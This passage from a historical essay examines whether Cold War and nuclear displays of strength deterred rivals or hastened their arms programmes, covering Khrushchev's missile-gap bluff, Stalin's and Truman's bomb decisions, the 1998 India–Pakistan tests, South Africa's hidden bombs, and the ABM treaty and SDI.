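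Sputnik seems to have mattered most for causes that had lacked votes, such as federal aid to education, and least for missiles, which already had money and priority. Even NASA had a fairly small budget in its first full year, about $330 million. That budget passed $5 billion in 1964, but most of the growth followed Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send astronauts to the moon, a few weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit.

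### Khrushchev's missile claims

Khrushchev's claims about missiles went well beyond what Sputnik had shown. Time's *Shooting Match* reported that in November 1957 he told Henry Shapiro, the Moscow correspondent of an American news agency, that Soviet missiles could not be stopped, and proposed a "peaceful rocket contest". On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. At the United Nations he compared rocket production to an automatic machine turning out sausages.

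Writers often misdate Khrushchev's remark about sausages. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) dates it to October 1957, citing a book by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner. But Time's *The Thunderer Departs* quotes it from a speech on disarmament that Khrushchev gave in New York in the week he flew home. A press report in Papers Past, *Khrushchev on Way Home*, dates that flight to 14 October 1960. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2019), a catalogue entry for archive film, lists a speech by him on disarmament on 11 October, which is almost certainly the one Time quoted. By October 1960 the American agencies had already made their highest estimates of the Soviet force, so the remark cannot explain them.

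Khrushchev probably had several purposes. His son Sergei Khrushchev, in *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, describes the claims as a way to deter an American attack cheaply. He writes that in 1956 the Soviet Union had 426 nuclear warheads and the United States had nearly eleven times as many. Matching the Americans weapon for weapon would have taken money that his father wanted for housing and farming, so the elder Khrushchev cut the navy's plans for large surface ships, held back bombers, relied on missiles, and bluffed until he had them. These are a son's recollections, but they fit what the Soviet Union did and did not build.

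Khrushchev also used the claims to pressure other governments. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a peace treaty with Germany on his terms, which would have undermined their position in West Berlin. The announcement about mass production came during that crisis. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that if the Americans believed they were far behind, they would decide against a build-up and give way on foreign policy.

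In about January 1958, the U.S. State Department interpreted some new Soviet gestures as an attempt to calm the anxieties that Soviet boasts had raised, and so to slow Western military preparations. If that interpretation is right, Khrushchev's government already saw that its boasts were frightening the West into arming, but it continued to make them.

The Soviet Union had done something similar with bombers at an air display in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, it seems to have flown the same ten aircraft past the stand several times in different formations. Observers counted at least twenty and assumed there might be forty. American analysts then overestimated Soviet bomber production for some time, and Congress approved extra money for American bombers.

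### Hundreds of missiles on paper

Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history released in 2011, describes how US intelligence agencies came to believe in a large Soviet ICBM force. In December 1957, after the two Sputniks, the agencies estimated that the Soviet programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. Analysts then began using Khrushchev's claims directly in their analysis. In a June 1959 paper, the CIA accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass production.

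There was some contrary evidence. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland, an aircraft company executive, learned that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 the panel had expected by then. It concluded that the pace was "deliberate" rather than a crash programme. The agencies accepted this in their next estimates. But they still thought the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers because it kept testing it, and they calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. Soviet leaders had in fact decided to deploy only a few. The SS-6 was a good rocket for launching satellites but a poor weapon, because it was huge and could not be kept fuelled for long.

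The table below compares the main estimates with the actual number of Soviet launchers. The figures are from Parkinson and Potter, except for the mid-1961 figures in the August 1960 rows, which come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 rows, which come from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A dash means that these sources give no figure.

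| Date of estimate and agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
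| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The majority estimate of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. The Air Force's estimate was the highest for every year from mid-1962 on, and it argued that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, not just deterrence. The Army and Navy were closest throughout. The Army's intelligence chief objected in an August 1960 footnote, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that the other agencies were wrong to dismiss the lack of evidence as insufficient evidence. Parkinson and Potter remark that the estimate's 36 footnotes suited the short-term interests of the separate services.

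The argument became public because senators and generals wanted it to. In 1959 the secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, and that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Many senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to get a comfortable answer. On 29 January, Senator Lyndon Johnson's committees questioned Allen Dulles harshly. Dulles answered that the change came from better evidence, and he was at least partly right, but he could not show that there were no undetected missiles.

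He then had his staff look much harder. By April 1960 an interagency group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them. The Air Force thought the search was missing launch sites, since American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, which ended these flights.

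Better sources soon followed. In August 1960 a satellite in the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. On 24 October a new Soviet ICBM exploded during its first test, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, and many others. American analysts pieced this together over the following months and realised that Moscow was working on a replacement for the SS-6, which weakened the assumption that it would deploy the SS-6 widely. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent.

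On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had warned of a missile gap for years, published the gist four days later. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced the American lead in a speech.

### Why the boast led to a build-up

Khrushchev wanted the Americans to believe he had a large missile force, and for some years most of them believed he soon would. They responded by building missiles of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this with a model in which states know too little about each other's capabilities. The historical record also suggests some simpler reasons.

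One reason is that Khrushchev mostly claimed a future advantage. His talk of factories turning out missiles was a warning that the threat would grow over the next year. In August 1960 the American agencies thought that the Soviet Union might be able to cripple the main American bomber bases in 1961. That left a little time, and the United States was rich and already had two ICBMs and a submarine missile in development. An opponent with no programme of its own, or no money, might have given way. The United States could move its bombers, speed up its programmes and wait for the new missiles to close the gap that Khrushchev described.

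The demands that came with the boasts probably made matters worse. Glaser argued, as described earlier, that a display should change a rival's opinion of a state's aims only if a hostile state is likelier to stage it than a peaceful one. Peaceful states do boast when they are frightened, and Sergei Khrushchev thinks this was true of his father's government. But a hostile state is much likelier than a peaceful one to boast during an ultimatum over Berlin. Dulles told the senators that Khrushchev believed he could take over the free world without war. This may have overstated Khrushchev's aim, but Khrushchev had given him good reason to expect more threats.

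Khrushchev also could not reassure anyone without giving up the bluff. At the Geneva summit of 1955, Eisenhower had proposed Open Skies, which would have let each side fly over the other's territory to check for preparations for a surprise attack. According to Sergei, his father rejected it because the flights would show how much weaker the Soviet Union was, and he feared this might tempt the United States to attack. He went on refusing inspections for the same reason. With only four launchers, he could not let inspectors count them and then accept a limit, as a state with a large arsenal could have. He could only ask to be trusted, and the gestures of early 1958 did not persuade the State Department.

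Even so, the bluff was not a complete failure from Moscow's point of view. The United States did not attack, though there is little sign that Eisenhower was considering it, and for several years Khrushchev had some of the prestige of a missile power without paying for the missiles. He may also have had other audiences in mind. *Time* expected his speech about sausages, nominally an appeal for disarmament, to make neutral countries press for a quick agreement. But the bluff did not get him Berlin, and Parkinson and Potter write that the first Berlin campaign withered away in the face of NATO's united response.

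### Why the build-up went on after 1961

Emery-Xu and colleagues report 40 American missiles against 4 Soviet ones in 1961, and more than 1,000 American missiles by 1965. The American ICBM force levelled off at 1,054 in 1967. The programme did not slow after September 1961, though it should have if belief in a missile gap had been its only cause.

The corrected estimate sharply cut the current number of Soviet launchers and reduced the June forecast for mid-1963 by at least half, but it still projected rapid growth from late 1962. It judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable and that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. It also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Penkovsky called the gap a hoax but warned in the same report that the Soviet Union would eventually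 have many missiles. A planner who accepted all of this could conclude that the United States was ahead and should still build quickly.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, later gave roughly this explanation. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but was able to build many, and that the United States had built up a large force as insurance because it could not be sure of Soviet intentions. He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large force. This was an unusually frank admission from the man who set the numbers, but it also flattered him by presenting a decision that involved a good deal of politics as ordinary prudence.

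Kennedy had political reasons to continue the missile buildup after the missile gap proved false. As a senator, he had backed the Air Force against Eisenhower, and he had campaigned for president on the gap. In March 1961, half a year before the corrected estimate, he asked Congress for money to speed up Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. Reversing the buildup that autumn would have meant telling the public that he had been wrong and telling the Air Force, which wanted many more Minutemen than it got, that it would get even fewer. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen after he knew that the gap was false.

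Khrushchev's boasts can account for at most some of the missiles that Kennedy added to Eisenhower's plans. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, and his last plans still included several hundred Minutemen as well as Atlas, Titan and Polaris. The air force's estimates and the 1960 election also contributed to the increase, and nobody can say exactly how much each factor mattered. I suspect the boasts affected the speed of the buildup more than its final size, because they helped to create the alarm in which Kennedy made his first requests, while the decisions on size came later and rested on fears about the future.

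The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, well within the range that the agencies had forecast in September 1961. It overtook the United States in ICBMs at the end of the decade, building the large force that McNamara had guarded against. By then, the Soviet buildup was at least partly a response to the American one.

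## Did nuclear tests deter rivals or hasten their bombs?

Nuclear explosions have usually made rivals hurry. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. President Harry Truman ordered work towards a hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet test, and in 1998 Pakistan tested 17 days after India. In all three cases the rival already had a programme. Hiroshima turned a small Soviet laboratory project into a huge industry, whereas Pakistan could already make a bomb and India's tests mainly affected when it tested. The evidence on whether the bombs then kept the peace is thinner.

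### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

Soviet spies told Moscow about the bomb years before Stalin made building one a priority. In October 1941 one of them, a Briton, passed on the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Moscow did nothing with it. German armies were advancing on the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

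A year later, after reports of German work on a bomb, Stalin signed the Soviet State Defense Committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942). The decree required the Academy of Sciences to resume research on nuclear fission and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge, but according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), his laboratory had only 100 staff in 1944, including support workers. That September Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had been studying 3,000 pages of new material on the uranium problem. He said that other countries had concentrated scientists and engineers on the problem as never before, and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory".

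In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The small request suggests that the end of the war in Europe was not the main cause of the bigger Soviet effort later that year. Peace freed scientists and factories, which could by itself explain the expansion, but the two men would then probably have asked for much more in May.

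### What the bombing changed

Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July 1945, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July. A week later, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual force. Stalin seemed uninterested, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him as telling his advisers, "We've got to work on Kurchatov and hurry things up."

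Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew the Americans planned to use the bomb on Japan. He thinks Hiroshima was a shock, partly because the bomb was more destructive than the Soviet leaders had expected. Stalin brought forward his attack on Japan by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him. On 20 August he signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that set up a Special Committee under Beria, with its own funds and authority over all atomic work. The edict also put Beria in charge of spying abroad on uranium and atomic bombs.

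*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records a January 1946 meeting at which Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. The war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country, but by 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

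Hiroshima proved to Stalin that the bomb could be built. Spies could describe a design, but Beria distrusted both spies and scientists, and he could not dismiss a destroyed city as disinformation. As Holloway (1994) writes in *Stalin and the bomb*, the crash programme came only after the Americans had shown that the bomb was feasible. The bombing also showed that the United States would use it. Nobody can say what Stalin would have done after the July test alone, since less than two weeks passed between Truman's hint and Hiroshima.

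Historians also disagree about what Stalin feared. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute named after Kurchatov, write that Soviet leaders thought their country would probably be the next target. Holloway doubts this, saying Stalin expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, he argues that Stalin saw the bombing as an attempt to intimidate him in the negotiations over Europe. The Wilson Center describes Stalin as wanting the bomb mainly for status and doubting its military value. In November 1945 he told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. But two months later he gave Kurchatov almost unlimited resources, which is better evidence of his views than the remark. Holloway's account fits both the remark and the spending, since a leader worried about diplomatic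 pressure would want the bomb quickly and belittle it until he had it.

American leaders got little diplomatic benefit from being the only ones with the bomb. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped to use it to pressure Moscow. But Stalin thought one concession would lead to demands for more, so he became harder to deal with. In 1948, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, he blockaded West Berlin. He avoided open war with the United States, perhaps partly because of the American bomb, but Holloway thinks he did not want a war anyway.

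Stalin faced no voters or hostile newspapers, so pressure at home cannot explain his haste. His scientists did feel pressure, because they expected Beria to punish them if the bomb failed. They chose to copy the American plutonium design, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had described, because it was quicker. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen plans, though more slowly, and that Stalin would have wanted one even if Truman had told him about the American project in advance.

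### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union set off its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. An American aircraft detected the radioactivity, and Truman told the public on 23 September. Four years after the first American bomb seemed very fast to Washington, but Kurchatov had first promised a Soviet bomb for 1947, and trouble with the first plutonium reactor helped delay it.

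The United States had been studying a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", since the war, but without much urgency or a working design. The Soviet test gave the bomb's supporters a strong argument. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Edward Teller wanted a weapon equal to 16 million tons of TNT, 800 times the power of the bombs used on Japan. The encyclopedia article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build* summarises the arguments for and against. The government's scientific advisers thought such a bomb was too destructive to be of military use and that building it would start a catastrophic arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did, and might take American restraint for weakness.

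Truman faced far more domestic pressure than Stalin did. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, demanded a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the *New York Times* published a long article about the weapon on 18 January 1950. Truman complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", although according to *History Today* he never seriously doubted what he would decide. Late that month Fuchs confessed in Britain to spying.

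On 31 January Truman sent the head of the Atomic Energy Commission a fairly modest order, according to NonproArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). The commission was to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department. But Truman also announced publicly that the work would continue, and the Soviet leaders responded to the announcement.

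Soviet scientists met in the summer of 1949 and recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria, who was busy with the atomic test, did nothing. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Beria acted as soon as the news from Washington appeared. He asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them around 24 February. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the enemy would soon have a very powerful new weapon and that the Soviet Union needed it too, despite the cost.

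A review of Holloway's book in The Independent concludes that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb, because the research had its own momentum. This is probably right. Soviet teams had been working on designs since 1948, partly with information from Fuchs. But Beria did not act on their recommendation for five months after the atomic test, then did so within weeks of Truman's announcement. Truman therefore seems to have sped up the Soviet decision rather than caused it. The Joint Chiefs were right that the Soviet Union was interested in the weapon, but the programme they recommended also made the Soviet government hurry.

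The first American test of a full hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, had much less effect than Truman's press statement, even though it yielded about ten megatons. Soviet analysts were not sure that the explosion was thermonuclear and had no estimate of its size. By the spring of 1954 they had aircraft collecting the radioactive debris that atmospheric tests spread over great distances. From the debris of that spring's American tests, they learned that the Americans had exploded hydrogen bombs, and Holloway thinks this led them to look for a more powerful design. In November 1955 they tested one that yielded 1.6 megatons. He believes the idea was their own, because the scientists wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it.

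The Soviet atomic test also led to a broader American review. On the day of the announcement, Truman ordered a re-examination of foreign and military policy in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". Officials finished the resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, in April 1950. It called for a large military build-up, but Truman did not commit himself to paying for it until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. The defence budget then more than tripled. Officials wrote the plan when they did because of the Soviet test, but most of the spending increase was due to the Korean War. Holloway adds that the American build-up made Soviet leaders think war was closer, and that they responded by enlarging the armies of their East European allies.

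### Why Pakistan could answer in 17 days

India carried out five underground nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, its first since 1974. Pakistan claimed five on 28 May and one more on 30 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Pakistan could not have built a bomb from nothing in that time. It already had the capability and lacked only a public demonstration. Its programme began in the early 1970s, after it lost the 1971 war with India and the territory that became Bangladesh, and India's 1974 test made the work more urgent. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device, so an American law, the Pressler Amendment, cut off military sales to the country.

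Pakistan had displayed its own capability a month before India's tests by launching the Ghauri missile. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the launch added to the tension but did not influence India's preparations. The Indian tests are therefore hard to treat as the first move in an exchange between the two countries.

The United States used threats and offers to try to stop Pakistan from testing. It imposed sanctions on India on 13 May, partly to show Pakistan what to expect. Pakistan had good reason to fear sanctions, since it had $30 billion of foreign debt and only $600 million in reserves, according to Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan*. But as South Asian Voices points out, Pakistan was already under American sanctions, so Washington had less left to take away.

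The main known inducement was 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid more than $600 million for but could not receive because of the Pressler Amendment. The offer depended on Congress lifting that ban, and the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported on 19 May that American officials hoped Pakistan would wait at least several days to give Congress time to consider it. Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister, later claimed that the American president had also offered $5 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *Youm-e-Takbeer, and a revelation* (2010). He was speaking to party workers on the anniversary of the tests and had every reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

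India's punishment also affected Pakistan's decision. American diplomats thought Pakistan was waiting to see whether the leaders of the big industrial countries, then meeting in Birmingham, would toughen sanctions on India. The Los Angeles Times (1998) considered tougher sanctions unlikely. If India could test and suffer only moderately, Pakistani leaders could expect the same. Washington did begin easing the sanctions within months and waived most of them in November.

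Sharif told President Bill Clinton by telephone that he was under considerable pressure at home and could give no assurances, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pakistan Gets Full-Court Press From U.S. on Tests*. The journalist Zehra (1998) also stressed this pressure in *Domestic Pressure Forces Nuclear Tests*, on the day of Pakistan's first tests. The pressure was probably real, since most Pakistanis would have seen silence after India's tests as weakness. But Sharif also had reason to mention it if he wanted a better offer or an excuse to refuse one. In public he gave a security reason, saying that India's tests had changed the region's "equilibrium" forever.

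### Kargil and the claim that open tests bring stability

After the tests, some officials and scholars in both countries argued that having nuclear weapons openly would make India and Pakistan more careful. The two prime ministers met in Lahore in February 1999 and promised to reduce nuclear risks. That winter and spring, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. India found them in May and spent two months driving them back. More than 500 Indian soldiers died by India's count, and Pakistan's losses remain in dispute. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

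People who believe nuclear weapons bring stability can point out that the 1999 fighting stayed in one area. In 1965, when Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir, India attacked across the international border towards Lahore. In 1999 the Indian government told its air force not to cross even the Line of Control, though this made the enemy's supplies harder to hit. But India also wanted American diplomatic support, which it might have lost by widening the war.

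Critics argue that Pakistani officers took the heights at Kargil because they thought the bomb would protect them from a full Indian response. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which a small war may look safer if neither side dares to fight a large one. But the officers could have reasoned this way without the tests, because both governments had assumed for about a decade that the other could build a bomb. Benazir Bhutto, whose second term as Pakistan's prime minister ended in 1996, later said that the army had brought her a similar plan. Kargil disproves the claim that openly having nuclear weapons would end fighting between the two countries, but it cannot show whether the 1998 tests made either side bolder or more careful.

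### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa built six atomic bombs without setting off a rival programme. Prime Minister John Vorster ordered the work in 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, and more than 1,000 people worked on the programme. His white minority government feared encirclement by hostile, Soviet-backed neighbours. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed in February 1990 and told parliament about them in March 1993.

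According to the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme*, in a serious crisis the South African government would have told one or more major powers, such as the United States, about its nuclear weapons in confidence, to persuade them to intervene. If that failed, it could have declared the weapons openly or tested one. The first disclosure would therefore have gone to a possible protector, but no such crisis occurred.

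Secrecy may have helped to prevent a race, but South Africa's neighbours could hardly have joined one. Angola and Mozambique were poor, newly independent and at war, with no nuclear industry. The Soviet Union, the great power South Africa feared most, already had thousands of warheads and did not need more to counter South Africa.

The secret was also incomplete. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* records that a Soviet satellite found the test site in the Kalahari Desert in July 1977. Moscow told Washington, several governments protested, and South Africa called off the test it was preparing. Foreign governments suspected a weapons programme from then on. It is also hard to draw a lesson from the case, since historians know about it only because de Klerk chose to disclose it after destroying the bombs. If another country hid a programme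 and a rival found out and responded in secret, neither side may have had any reason to admit it.

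## When has a display of strength led to restraint?

Clear cases are hard to find. American claims of success from the Cold War look weaker once the dates are compared. A speech in October 1961 ended Khrushchev's bluff about missiles, but within a year he was shipping missiles to Cuba. The American missile defence programme probably helped to produce the 1972 treaty that limited such defences, although both countries went on adding warheads. Ronald Reagan's plan for a space-based missile shield worried Soviet leaders, but they decided not to copy it mainly because they expected to counter it cheaply. Germany's retreat from the naval race around 1912 is a better example of restraint, but it followed years of British shipbuilding.

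### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told business leaders in Virginia that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. His figures included more than 600 heavy bombers and six Polaris submarines at sea. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so solid that Washington had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

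Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but now he learned that the Americans knew it too. Mahnken treats revealing what a government has learned about a rival's weakness as a separate choice, and says that Kennedy called Khrushchev's bluff by doing so. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later wrote that American superiority must have frightened Soviet leaders less than the Americans' knowledge of it. By his account, officials also briefed allied governments, including some that Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same thing from its own agents.

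Gilpatric's speech may have discouraged Khrushchev from setting a new deadline over Berlin, but it cannot have caused him to drop the old one, which he withdrew on 17 October 1961, four days before Gilpatric spoke. Khrushchev had threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of that year, which would have put Western access to the city in doubt. The case that the speech succeeded rests on the fact that he never signed it. But the Berlin Wall, begun in August, had already stopped the flow of refugees that made the matter urgent for him.

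Some historians, among them Michael Beschloss, think the speech humiliated Khrushchev and helped lead him to put missiles in Cuba. Once his bluff had been exposed, he needed real weapons that could reach the United States, and his intercontinental missiles were few and slow to build. He had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. The Soviet plan called for 40 launchers there, when the Soviet Union had only 38 intercontinental missile launchers at home. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave the defence of Cuba as his main purpose, but he also mentioned evening out the balance of power.

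Khrushchev had other reasons for putting missiles in Cuba. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro, and it had put its own missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev seems to have settled on the idea only in the spring of 1962, about half a year after the speech. The American lead would have existed even if Gilpatric had said nothing, and newspapers had already printed the new estimate in September. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of hearing it announced. The speech most likely made the imbalance more urgent for Khrushchev by taking away his easiest way of hiding it.

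Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba in the face of stronger American forces, one of the clearest cases of backing down in the Cold War. But his restraint did not extend to the wider missile competition. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

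### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara explained the American missile build-up and announced that the United States would build Sentinel, a thin system of interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. He justified it as a defence against China. He argued against a larger system aimed at the Soviet Union because he expected Moscow to build enough extra missiles to get through.

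The Soviet Union had been building interceptors around Moscow for several years. At a summit in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit such systems. Kosygin answered that defensive weapons saved lives and that the two sides should worry about offensive ones. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

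Supporters of missile defence credit the American programme for this change, citing the timing of two events. On 24 June 1968 the Senate defeated an attempt to delay Sentinel. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said Moscow was ready to discuss limiting both offensive and defensive missiles. President Richard Nixon then redesigned the system to protect American missile silos, renamed it Safeguard, and argued that his negotiators needed it as a bargaining chip. By 1970 the Soviet side was asking for a treaty on defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well.

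The timing is less convincing as evidence once earlier events are included. Kosygin had told Johnson by March 1967, half a year before the Sentinel announcement, that he was willing to discuss both kinds of weapon. Three days also seems too short for a Senate vote to have changed the Soviet leadership's mind. By then the Soviet Union had other reasons to negotiate. It was catching up in intercontinental missiles, so it could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority, and it had cut back its plans for the Moscow system, which was proving hard to build.

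The American programme probably did more to shape the bargain than to start the talks. Moscow worried that the Americans would build a better defence than its own, so a limit on both sides' defences gave it something it wanted in return for limiting its missiles. Soviet restraint depended on the Americans accepting the same limit, which makes this different from ordinary deterrence. If Washington had displayed the programme but refused to bargain over it, the likelier result would have been more Soviet missiles, as McNamara had predicted.

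The Soviet interceptors support his prediction. The United States developed missiles that could each carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, partly to overwhelm the defences around Moscow, and began deploying them in 1970. The agreement on offensive weapons that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads, and the number of American warheads more than doubled during the decade. The Soviet Union followed with missiles of the same kind.

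Brendan Green, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, wrote a book about why the two governments kept competing. According to the summary in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, he argues that nuclear stalemate is more fragile than most theorists suppose, so governments had rational reasons to seek advantages that might help them in a crisis, reassure allies or strain a rival's resources. On that account, the treaty closed one line of competition, and the two governments moved their effort to others they still thought worth pursuing.

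### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the plans Moscow dropped

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear missiles useless. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, interceptors and sensors, many of them in space. It revealed an ambition more than a capability, since nobody had a working system. Reagan presented SDI as protection, but Soviet leaders feared it was preparation for an attack, because a shield that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

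According to a popular account, the Soviet Union gave way in arms control and finally in the Cold War because it saw that it could not keep up. Mahnken believes that American technology had a marked effect on Soviet leaders. He quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that they were convinced American technical potential "had scored again". He adds that an expensive contest in missile defence looked especially unattractive to leaders who knew about their country's economic problems and its lag in computers. This shows that they took Reagan seriously, but not how they responded.

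Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, tested the popular account against Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). Many of the documents come from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who dealt with the defence industry. In 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons, but it never grew into a full counterpart to SDI, which would have been enormously expensive. Soviet scientists, with the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov prominent among them, had advised that the country could defeat an American shield far more cheaply than it could build one. Decoys would confuse the sensors, extra warheads would use up the interceptors, and missiles with faster-burning engines would give weapons in space less time to hit them.

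Some of the work the Soviet Union abandoned was also older than Reagan's speech. Designers had been working since the 1970s on Skif, an orbiting station that would carry a laser. They launched a test version in May 1987, but it turned the wrong way after separating from its rocket and fell into the Pacific. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was by then campaigning against weapons in space and did not approve another launch.

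The Soviet Union held back from building its own space shield, partly because of American technology. Soviet planners concluded that copying the shield was unnecessary, rather than that competing was hopeless, as the usual logic of deterrence would predict. They kept modernising the missiles that the shield was meant to stop, and a few of these projects outlasted the Soviet Union. Avangard, the hypersonic glider that Putin unveiled in March 2018, goes back to a Soviet design from the late 1980s for getting past American defences. Mahnken notes that Russia declared it operational in December 2019.

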